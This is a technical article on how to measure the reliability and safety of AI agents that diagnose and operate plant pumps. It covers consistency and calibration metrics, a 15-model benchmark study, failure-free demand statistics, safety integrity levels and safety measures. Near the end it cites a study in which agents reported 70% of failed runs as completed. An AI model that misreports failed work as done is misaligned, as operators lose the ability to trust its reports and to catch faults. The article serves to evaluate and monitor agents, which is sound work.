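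To test prompt robustness, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and fragments like those of real users. An operator might type "Does the bearing on pump 3 need replacing before Saturday's shutdown?" one week and "p3 brg ok til sat??" the next. Someone who knows the plant needs to check the rewritten requests. Stopping a pump and isolating it sound similar in ordinary English, but isolating it also cuts it off from power and flow so that a mechanic can work on it safely. If a language model swaps the two while rewriting a request, the agent should behave differently.

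Fault robustness is tested by fault injection, the deliberate introduction of errors to see how a system responds. In the experiment, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections made up 90% of the faults, and truncated, malformed or empty responses made up the other 10%. These faulty responses most resemble missing sensor readings. They are probably more dangerous in a plant than an obvious fault like a timeout, because an agent could mistake an empty vibration record for a quiet pump.

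The agents also had to handle fewer faults than the 20% figure suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool tries to recover up to three times before it passes on a fault, with a 30% chance of success on the first attempt, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. (In the accompanying text, the agent makes the retries, but the odds are the same.) All three attempts fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so an agent would meet a lasting fault in about 2% of its calls and an empty response in roughly one call out of 2,400. If the experiment ran this way, a high score is weak evidence that an agent can handle missing data.

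None of the three ratios shows how accurate the agent is or which diagnoses changed. An agent that diagnoses 20% of faults correctly both before and after a change gets a perfect 1.0. So does one that now misdiagnoses ten faults it used to get right and correctly diagnoses ten it used to get wrong, even if the first ten are the serious ones. A plant should therefore report the ratio with a list of the individual cases that changed.

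### Whether the stated confidence means anything

A plant might let an agent open work orders by itself when its confidence is high and send everything else to an engineer. This works only if confidence and success go together, and it can fail in two separate ways.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. Suppose the pump agent states 90% confidence in 50 diagnoses and gets 40 right (80%), then states 60% in another 50 and gets 25 right (50%). The gap is ten percentage points in both groups, so its calibration score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The researchers sort the answers into ten bands of confidence and weight each band's gap by the number of answers in it. The gap is unreliable in bands with few answers. The score also does not distinguish overconfidence, which can get the wrong repair approved, from underconfidence, which wastes engineers' time.

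Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. It is measured as the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The agent above has 65 successes and 35 failures, which make 2,275 pairs, and its score is 0.66. Random confidence would give 0.5. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, and its confidence doesn't help users choose which diagnoses to check.

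The Brier score combines both properties, and the researchers use it alone as the score for predictability. The agent in the example gets 0.785. The agent that always states 80% gets a higher score, 0.84, even though its confidence can't be used to pick out doubtful diagnoses. The Brier score depends heavily on accuracy, so it is a poor guide to whether a confidence threshold would work, and discrimination is the figure to use for that.

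The researchers obtained the confidence figures by asking each agent for a number from 0 to 100 after it had finished the task. In suggestion or approval mode, the engineer would still see that number before anything happened to the pump. In automatic mode, the number would arrive after the agent had acted, so a plant would have to ask for it before the agent acts and measure calibration again. The plant would also need to know which diagnoses were right, which it can learn from recorded faults with confirmed repairs.

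It helps to interpret an agent's consistency alongside its stated confidence. For Pan and colleagues, reliable reasoning means, among other things, that repeated runs do not contradict each other when the system claims certainty. Three different diagnoses of the same pump at 40% confidence each would at least prompt an engineer to inspect it, but at 95% each they would be a serious fault in the agent.

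### The experiment with 15 models

The researchers tested models released between March 2024 and May 2026:

- OpenAI: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 (with and without reasoning) and GPT-5.5
- Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- Anthropic: Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed these 15 and had no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or any other newer model.

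Each model ran as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and each has one correct answer. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to book, change or cancel flights, and it checks whether the agent leaves the database in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the experiment used the other 26. Every agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in parallel calculations and the load on the servers. The researchers acknowledge that agents in ordinary use, at higher temperatures, may be less consistent.

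Their main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while overall reliability, the average of the three group scores, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 without reasoning illustrate the pattern. The GAIA scores below come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, and the others from its pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

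| | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Fault robustness | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled, but outcome consistency barely changed. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 for consistency, which means its answers to between 42% and 63% of the questions were right in some runs and wrong in others. This range follows from how tasks are scored. With five runs, a task loses 0.64 points for a four-to-one split and 0.96 for a three-to-two split, and the average loss was 0.40.

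Google's models are an exception to the discouraging results. Outcome consistency rose between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, from 0.73 to 0.84 on GAIA and from 0.73 to 0.86 on τ-bench. The 15 models' averages across the two benchmarks ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Even with a score of 0.84 on GAIA, a model succeeds on some runs and fails on others for at least a sixth of the questions, which would be too many for an agent that operates a pump without approval.

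Most agents chose similar actions from run to run but took them in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the consistency of its mix of actions and 0.53 for the consistency of their order. Its resource consistency was 0.61, which means that its resource use typically varied between runs by about half the average. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, which increases the variation between runs.

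Robustness to faults and changed formats was close to 1 for most models, so these tests no longer separate good agents from better ones. GPT-5.2's fault robustness of only 0.62 on GAIA is hard to explain when just 2% of calls had lasting faults. Either the model handled faults very poorly or the faults were injected differently from the pseudocode. Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. Prompt robustness on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, so the least robust agent lost about a third of its successes when requests were reworded to look hastily typed.

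Calibration clearly improved in recent models, especially Claude, but discrimination did not improve reliably. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an accuracy of about 80% on both benchmarks and good outcome consistency, but its discrimination was 0.57 on GAIA and 0.52 on τ-bench. Sending its least confident answers to a person would therefore have worked little better than sending answers at random. Its Brier score on GAIA was 0.80, worse than the 0.84 an agent with the same accuracy would have scored by stating 79% confidence every time. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, only just above the 0.837 it would have scored by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

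The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy partly reflects how the researchers built the overall score. Robustness makes up a third of the score and had little room to rise, since it averaged at least 0.84 for every model. Outcome consistency and discrimination are better evidence for the claim, because both had plenty of room to rise and several new models improved little on them.

The final version of the experiment also fixed flaws in the testing software. Agents could find GAIA's answers in an input file or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark, and the benchmark's name appeared in file paths. A plant that tests agents on old faults runs a similar risk if the agent can open the closed work order that records the repair. Another bug made agents fail every task with an Excel file. A bug like this lowers accuracy but raises outcome consistency, because failing every time counts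 as consistent.

### Objections to the metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that reliability needs its own metrics because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. These metrics may become unnecessary if agents become capable enough, since an agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition. The paper agrees that this holds for perfect accuracy, but argues that current models are far from it on realistic tasks.

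The objection is stronger than this reply implies, because accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. The minimum outcome consistency is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The metric therefore adds little on a benchmark that agents have almost mastered, and models newer than the 15 may already be closer to that point. In a plant, the pattern of the remaining failures still matters, because an agent with 99% accuracy would fail about 30 times in 3,000 demands. High accuracy on clean recordings also doesn't show how an agent will perform after someone renames the tags.

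Identical behaviour is not always desirable either. The researchers give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time, and they concede that an agent with several routes to a solution may cope better with obstacles. They let users leave out or reweight any metric that doesn't suit the task. A plant could reasonably require a pump agent to give the same diagnosis from the same data and follow a fixed order for the switch-over, while letting it consult the records in any order. If the data archive is down, the agent should be able to take the vibration reading from another source. But a vendor allowed to choose the weights could drop whichever metric its agent fails, so the plant should choose them before the test.

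Neither benchmark is industrial, and the researchers say the two cover a narrow part of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold per benchmark (the software that gives the model its tools and passes on the results), and a different scaffold could change the scores. The figures for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash therefore can't be assumed to hold for a maintenance agent built on the same model. The method transfers much better, because a plant can apply the formulas to its own recorded faults, and later benchmarks with industrial tasks can use them too.

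None of the ten metrics includes operating time. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The researchers argue that this definition doesn't yet apply to agents, because they have no agreed definition of failure, no known distribution of demands and no fixed operating conditions. Their argument holds for an assistant that may visit any website, but the definition is much easier to apply to a pump agent with a short list of tools, a known set of pumps and a written definition of failure.

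## Why a failure rate needs operating time, and how much

An engineer can't judge a pump agent that has failed 12 times without knowing how much work it did. Twelve failures in 3,000 demands is a failure rate of 0.4%, but in 60 demands it is 20%. Reliability engineers call this amount of use exposure. According to Pan and colleagues, people who run AI systems rarely record it. Self-driving cars are an exception, because companies that test them in California have to report their mileage along with their failures.

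### Disengagements per mile

The failures in the Californian reports are disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 of them, from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars had 224 and Zoox's had 58. But the published rates imply that Waymo drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox fewer than 100,000, so Zoox's cars disengaged about seven times as often per mile. The last column of the table follows from the published standard errors.

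| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month | 95% range for that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

The monthly changes come from a Poisson model, the standard model for counting events that happen independently of each other. For each company, it assumes that

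expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

Here α sets the starting rate and β sets the trend. Each month the rate per mile is multiplied by e^β, so an e^β below 1 means the cars are becoming more reliable, which engineers call reliability growth. Cruise's e^β was 0.930, which would reduce the rate by 58% if it continued for a year.

Judging whether a trend is real requires knowing how much the monthly counts normally vary. In a Poisson model the variance equals the mean, so a month with nine expected events would typically have between six and twelve. Pan and colleagues checked this assumption by squaring the gap between each month's actual and expected count, dividing by the expected count, and averaging the results (with an adjustment for the number of fitted parameters). If the assumption holds, the result should be about 1. It was 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox,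 but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. The extra variation at Waymo and Pony AI may have arisen because bad months clustered, or because the companies changed their fleets or routes.

Multiplying each standard error by the square root of that figure allows for the extra variation. This raises Waymo's standard error from 0.011 to 0.016. Before the correction, Waymo's β of −0.021 was almost two standard errors below zero, which looks like weak evidence of improvement. After it, β is only 1.3 standard errors below zero, which could easily be chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress. Cruise and Pony AI still show clear improvement after the correction.

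These figures are too old to describe today's cars. They also don't rank the four companies by safety, because a disengagement is not a crash and a car on a quiet suburban road meets fewer situations that cause one to disengage than a car in a city centre. The method would still work for a plant if it counted demands instead of miles and recorded the agent's version beside each month's count.

### Hours, demands or tool calls

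The same record can give very different failure rates depending on the unit, and a vendor would be tempted to quote the lowest. Suppose the pump agent was switched on from January to June, which is 4,344 hours, and answered 3,000 demands with five tool calls each. Its 12 failures come to 2.8 per 1,000 hours, 4 per 1,000 demands or 0.8 per 1,000 tool calls.

The right unit for a failure rate depends on when the agent can fail. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, distinguish functions that act on demand from those that run continuously, and point out that one device can do both. A household fuse carries current all day and breaks the circuit only when the current is too high. An agent that diagnoses pump faults at an engineer's request acts on demand. If it also monitors vibration data around the clock, it can miss a fault that nobody asked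 about, and a failure rate per question would not include that miss. The plant would need a second rate, per operating hour or per actual fault.

Risk may also be concentrated in a few moments. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests a failure rate per flight rather than per hour for aircraft control, because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing. For an agent that switches from a damaged pump to its standby, the equivalent is a failure rate per switch-over. An hourly rate would look excellent because it would include thousands of quiet hours between switch-overs.

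### How many failure-free demands are enough

An agent with no recorded failures can still have a failure rate above zero. Suppose it fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the other demands. The chance that it gets through n demands without failing is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 1,000 demands without a failure is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Plant operators could easily see such a run and overestimate the agent's reliability.

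To rule out a failure probability of p or worse with 95% confidence, the clean run must be so long that an agent that bad would manage it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small values of p, the number of failure-free demands needed is roughly 3 divided by p, so showing a failure probability ten times lower takes about ten times as many. Showing a probability below 1 in 100 takes 299 failure-free demands, below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956.

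Failures during the test increase the number of demands needed. To show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, the plant would need about 4,740 demands with one failure and about 6,300 with two. The same method can be used to calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate from an observed one. The pump agent failed 12 times in 3,000 demands, an observed rate of 0.4%, and the plant could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.65%.

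The thresholds above are also the limits of the safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. A SIL applies to a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, and limits how often it may fail dangerously. For functions that are rarely called on, each SIL is a band of failure probabilities per demand. The bands in the table come from a glossary by the software vendor itemis. The table also shows how many failure-free demands are needed to show that a function is below the upper limit of its band.

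| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Functions that run continuously have limits on dangerous failures per hour, and these are much harder to test. Even SIL 1, the lowest level, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years on a single system.

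Engineers disagree about whether such numbers apply to software at all. According to itemis, the numbers cover random hardware failures, and nobody can meaningfully assign a probability to a fault in a program or a specification. The standard therefore also sets requirements for how developers work. Ladkin and Littlewood object that if a safety function has a reliability target, the software that carries it out has one too, and someone should demonstrate that the software meets it. They know of very few cases where anyone has. Their position is more convincing for agents, because a flaw in the software may be permanent, but the inputs that trigger it arrive unpredictably, and plant operators need to know how often they do.

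The SIL bands are useful here for comparison, but this does not mean that an agent could achieve a SIL by answering 2,995 questions correctly. A diagnostic agent is not a safety function, and a wrong diagnosis is not always dangerous.

By that measure, current trials are very small. In the Eramet mining pilot, Guerin and colleagues estimated from the bill for model use that their agents had answered 40 to 70 queries in twelve weeks, and nobody checked the answers against a standard. Even if every answer had been right, that would show only that the failure rate was below about 7% (for 40 queries) or 4% (for 70). At that pace, it would take roughly 10 to 17 years without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. A plant could show the same in six months if its agent handled 3,000 queries without a failure, so the number of queries matters far more than the length of the trial.

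### When 3,000 demands count for far fewer

The formula assumes that each demand is an independent test with the same chance of failure, and that someone notices every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood warn that companies often infer a safety level from their operating hours without checking such conditions.

They also require future inputs to follow exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones. Some industrial software has a maintenance mode that is switched on by a particular combination of inputs, and its normal function routinely fails in that mode. If that combination never occurred in the old plant but sometimes occurs in the new one, a long record without failures is no guide to how the software will perform there. Conditions that nobody thought to record can matter too. In one assessment, developers were certain that their program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working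 properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. A pump agent's record from January to June might likewise be a poor guide to its performance during an annual shutdown in August.

Two of Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions are that the software is deterministic and keeps no memory between demands. A language model whose output varies at random doesn't meet the first, but it can still have a constant probability of failure, which is all the formula requires. Memory is a bigger problem. If an agent stores a wrong conclusion about a pump and consults it next time, one failure makes the next more likely. Clearing its memory after each demand would restore the condition, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned.

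#### Demands that resemble one another

Failures often come in clusters even when a system has no memory. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe how a system can enter conditions it handles badly and stay there for many inputs in a row. In their model, x is the probability that any given run fails, and λ is the probability that a run fails if the previous one did. The runs are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is larger.

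Clustering can make a long record much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the 3,000 demands came from 60 pumps, with 50 questions about each, and the agent gets either every question about a given pump right or every one wrong. The plant has then in effect run only 60 tests. If the agent made no errors, the plant could conclude that it fails on fewer than about 4.9% of such pumps, whereas the formula applied to 3,000 demands would give 0.1%. For most agents, the right bound is probably somewhere between the two. A plant can estimate it better by reporting how many different pumps, fault types and operating conditions its demands covered.

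#### Rare and severe failures

A single failure rate can also hide the failures that matter most. The pump agent's worst mistake might be to start a pump while a mechanic is working on it. If only one demand in a hundred concerns a pump under repair, 3,000 demands include about 30 chances to make that mistake. The other demands don't test for it, so a clean record shows only that the agent would make the mistake in less than 9.5% of such cases.

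Severe failures therefore need their own count and exposure. Pan and colleagues similarly advise against pooling collisions with disengagements for cars unless a model accounts for the difference in severity. The type of error matters as well. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether a car's safety monitor should intervene. The software can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They found that logs which record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the analyst tries to use them cautiously. A pump agent's log should likewise separate missed faults from false alarms.

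#### Errors that people correct or never notice

Disengagements also depend on people. Pan and colleagues note that the count misses hazardous driving if nobody takes over. An industrial agent in approval mode has the same problem. The log shows a successful repair if the engineer quietly corrects a wrong diagnosis before she approves the work order, and it may also show one if she approves the wrong diagnosis and the technician replaces a sound bearing.

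Errors that the engineer corrects are easy to count, because the plant can record every correction as a failure of the agent. Errors that she misses are harder to count. If she notices only half of the agent's errors, 2,995 demands without a recorded failure show a failure rate below 2 in 1,000, and the plant would need 5,990 to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. Few plants know what share of errors their engineers notice, but they could estimate it by having a second expert check a random sample of approved cases without seeing the first decision.

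Interventions are also hard to evaluate because they change what happens next. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a car that brakes and stays safe may not have needed to brake. To judge the decision, an analyst needs a model to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. If a pump agent recommends replacing a bearing, the technician can at least cut open the old one to check for damage, but if it recommends running the pump at lower speed and the pump keeps working, nobody knows whether the change was necessary.

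### What a new version does to old evidence

All of these calculations assume that the agent stays the same. Like Pan and colleagues, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats testing as evidence of reliability only for the version tested.

If applied strictly, this rule limits how low a failure rate a plant can show. Suppose the pump agent handles 500 demands a month and the supplier replaces the model every three months. Each version then handles 1,500 demands, and even with no failures the plant can show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 500. Ten years of operation would not improve on that if the evidence restarted with every version. To show a rate below about 1 in 1,000, the plant would have to keep one version for six months, get more demands per month, or justify counting some evidence from earlier versions.

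*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to carry over part of an old operating record to new conditions. An assessor states how confident she is that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, and the method calculates from this how much the old record should count. In the paper's example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The share of adverse situations falls from 14% to 9%, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter situations replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off, so a much longer winter record would add little.

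That gain is modest, even though the car's software stayed the same and weather and traffic data supported the assessor's judgement. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. When the plant switches to a new language model, it has less evidence to rely on, because a model can improve overall but get worse at something specific, as GPT-5.5 did in discrimination on GAIA.

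Fixing a failure creates a new version too. Littlewood and Wright explain in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that assessors of such software commonly require developers to remove every known fault, so a failure during testing leads to a repair. For an agent, the repair might be a new line in the prompt that tells it how to read slow-running pumps. The agent may then read them correctly, or it may start to misread the fast ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way to become confident in a fix seems to be to run the system for a long time without a failure caused by it.

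Reliability growth models use the times between successive failures, over the whole history of failures and repairs, to estimate how reliable the latest version is. They work reasonably well for modest reliability targets, but each improvement takes longer than the last. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 time units, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units.

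This is because testers find the most frequent faults first. The remaining faults show up rarely, so they take longer to find, and removing one makes less difference. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Agents may not follow this pattern as closely, because a supplier's new model can replace all of an agent's old weaknesses with new ones at once, whereas a conventional program changes only when its developers change it. A plant can check this by fitting the trend from the car study to its own failures per demand, with a separate term for each version.

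### The limits of testing

In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish the reliability required of the most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used a target typical of aircraft control, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would average about ten billion hours between failures. Testing one unit until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 units at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

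Testing would still take too long if developers fixed faults as they found them. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued to the aircraft target, developers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If she starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

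t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give an even chance of another thousand, and twelve weeks without failure give an even chance of another twelve. To expect a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand, she would essentially have had to expect that before she started.

Littlewood and Strigini then considered what else could justify such a belief. Even if all of a developer's first five systems met their targets, an observer who began with no opinion could give the sixth only a (5 + 1)/(5 + 2) chance of doing so, or about 86%. Mathematical proofs apply to a description of the system, and that description may not match the plant. Independently written versions of the same program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one kind, but they did not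 expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Their argument is sound for the targets they had in mind, and it is a good reason not to let an agent replace a plant's emergency shutdown system on the strength of a trial. But it does not explain why there are so few failure rates for agents that draft work orders or diagnose pumps. A pump-diagnosis agent that fails 2.8 times per 1,000 hours is in the range that Butler and Finelli called low reliability, where a few months of records are enough to measure the rate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that others had credited them with a fixed limit they had never set, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand. The reliability that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

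Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception that fits many industrial agents. If a system receives inputs rarely but processes them quickly, testers can run years of demands in a short time. At 90 seconds per answer, the 2,995 demands that would take the mining pilot at least ten years would take about three days on recorded or simulated cases. As Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011, the doubt is then about whether the test set-up is realistic and whether it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

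### Adding what the plant already knows

The zero-failure formula does not account for anything that happened before the first demand. An agent that has correctly diagnosed hundreds of old faults needs the same 2,995 demands without a failure as an untested one. Bayesian methods take such earlier evidence into account. The assessor describes her beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, the prior, and updates it with results from the field.

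When there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid needing a complete prior. The assessor states only what she can defend, for example that she is 80% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the final claim.

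For a run of n clean demands, the worst case is easy to describe. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure probability is no higher than a goal ε, and let b be the limit she wants to demonstrate. The most pessimistic prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. Her confidence that the agent meets the limit is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

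With ε at 1 in 10,000 and b at 1 in 1,000, reaching 95% confidence takes 1,731 clean demands if θ is 80% and 830 if θ is 90%. If θ is 50%, it takes 3,270, which is more than the simple formula requires. Prior evidence can therefore shorten a trial by half or more, but only if it is strong. Bayesian confidence is the probability that the agent meets the limit, while classical confidence describes how rarely a worse agent would pass the test.

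For an agent built on a language model, strong prior evidence is hard to find. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests using evidence that a design is sound, such as the verification of a vehicle's safety subsystems, along with the quality of the development process. Nobody can verify a language model in this way, but the software around it may be simple enough to verify. If a separate program blocks every start command to a pump under repair, engineers can inspect and test that program, and they may have good reason to be 90% confident in it before the trial begins. Confidence in the agent's diagnoses has to come from recorded faults, and a plant needs a large and varied set of them to justify claiming 90%.

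The method can also show when more testing won't help. Salako and Zhao considered an assessor who was not certain that the tests were independent. As failure-free results accumulated, her confidence in the system first rose and then fell, because a very long run without failures makes it more plausible that the tests are too easy or that nobody is detecting the failures. This effect doesn't occur if the system might be completely free of faults, but nobody can claim that possibility for an agent built on a language model. In some of their cases, a few isolated failures led to more confidence than none. Plant operators who have seen no failures should therefore examine how they check the agent's answers before they extend the trial.

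Plants can start using an agent while they are still collecting evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues, called confidence bootstrapping, in which operators of self-driving cars begin with a small deployment to limit what can go wrong while confidence is low. Each period of safe operation supports a stronger prediction for the next, and the operators expand the deployment as confidence grows. A plant could start its pump agent in suggestion mode on ten pumps that have standbys, and add pumps only as the number of checked demands grows. Moving to automatic mode would need a new calculation.

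## Measuring safety when actions have physical effects

A failure rate counts a needless work order and an injured mechanic as one failure each. To separate them, engineers commonly define risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its expected severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses this definition for the two metrics that it keeps out of its overall score. One is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule. The other is the severity of those violations, with a weight of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. If a task contains several violations, only the worst one counts. The safety score is

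1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight of the violations)

### Why an average hides rare catastrophes

Suppose one pump agent opens a needless work order in 8% of its tasks, which is a low-severity violation with a weight of 0.25. In 2% of its tasks, another agent starts a pump that is under repair, which is a high-severity violation with a weight of 1.0. Both agents score 0.98, because 1 − 0.08 × 0.25 and 1 − 0.02 × 1.0 are equal. With these weights, starting a pump while a mechanic is working on it counts as only four times as bad as opening a needless work order.

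Averaging safety with other scores makes this worse. If the second agent scored 0.8 for consistency, 0.8 for predictability and 0.9 for robustness, its average would be 0.83. Including safety would raise it to 0.87, even though the agent endangers someone in one task out of fifty. The researchers therefore leave safety out of the average and set a hard constraint that it must not decline.

A plant could make the weights rise more steeply with severity, but no weight helps if a catastrophe never occurs during the test. Severe violations therefore still need a separate count and exposure figure.

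### Six measures for a plant

The researchers used a language model to judge whether an agent had broken a rule. A plant has better evidence, because its sensors and safety systems record what happened to the equipment. The table lists six measures that a plant would need before letting an agent act on equipment.

| Measure | Calculation | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-action rate | Forbidden actions attempted ÷ all attempts to change equipment | Trace, state of the plant at each action, list of forbidden actions |
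| Departures from operating limits | Number, length and size of departures per 1,000 hours | Sensor history, permitted limits, times of the agent's actions |
| Demands on safety systems | Trips and blocked commands caused by the agent ÷ operating hours | The safety system's own log, on the same clock as the trace |
| Time to detect and recover | Minutes from the wrong action to its discovery, and from there to normal operation | Trace, alarms, operators' actions, sensor history |
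| Fallback success | Successful moves to a safe state ÷ attempts | Planned tests and real events |
| Unnecessary stops | Stops of healthy equipment ÷ operating hours | Record of stops, inspection after each one |

The harmful-action rate should include attempts that an interlock blocked. A blocked command does no damage, but it shows what the agent would have done without the interlock.

Departures from limits need a baseline, such as a similar period without the agent, because pumps also overheat when no agent is running. Limits on single sensors can also miss dangerous combinations, such as flow, temperature and vibration that are all slightly abnormal. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) found that every model it tested reliably compared single readings with their thresholds, but none gave a precautionary warning when several readings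 were elevated together. The plant's engineers would have to set separate limits for such combinations.

Demands on safety systems matter because every safety system sometimes fails. Suppose an emergency shutdown fails once in 200 demands, which is within the SIL 2 band, and the process normally needs it once in ten years. The shutdown would then fail when needed about once in 2,000 years. If an agent's mistakes add two demands a year, it would fail when needed about once in 95 years. The risk is then 21 times as high, even though the shutdown system is unchanged and the plant may have had no accident.

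The agent's own report is a poor way to time detection and recovery. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) studied commands that change on their way from a language model to the program that runs them. In one set of tests, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs (70%) as completed. In production use, a retry did not recover 144 of 306 such failures. If the pump agent reports that the standby is running, the plant should count the recovery as complete only after the flow sensor confirms it.

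A separate monitor could detect some failures sooner. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes one that estimates how likely an agent is to fail, for example within the next three steps, based on the steps it has taken so far. A monitor that stops the agent at every warning will also interrupt some runs that would have succeeded, and the plant should count those too.

To measure fallback success, the plant first has to define a safe state. Stopping a pump protects a mechanic working on it but may endanger a reactor that still needs cooling. Real fallbacks will probably be too rare to give a success rate, so the plant has to trigger some deliberately. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one fallback in a hundred fails would take 299 successful tests in a row, by the formula for failure-free demands.

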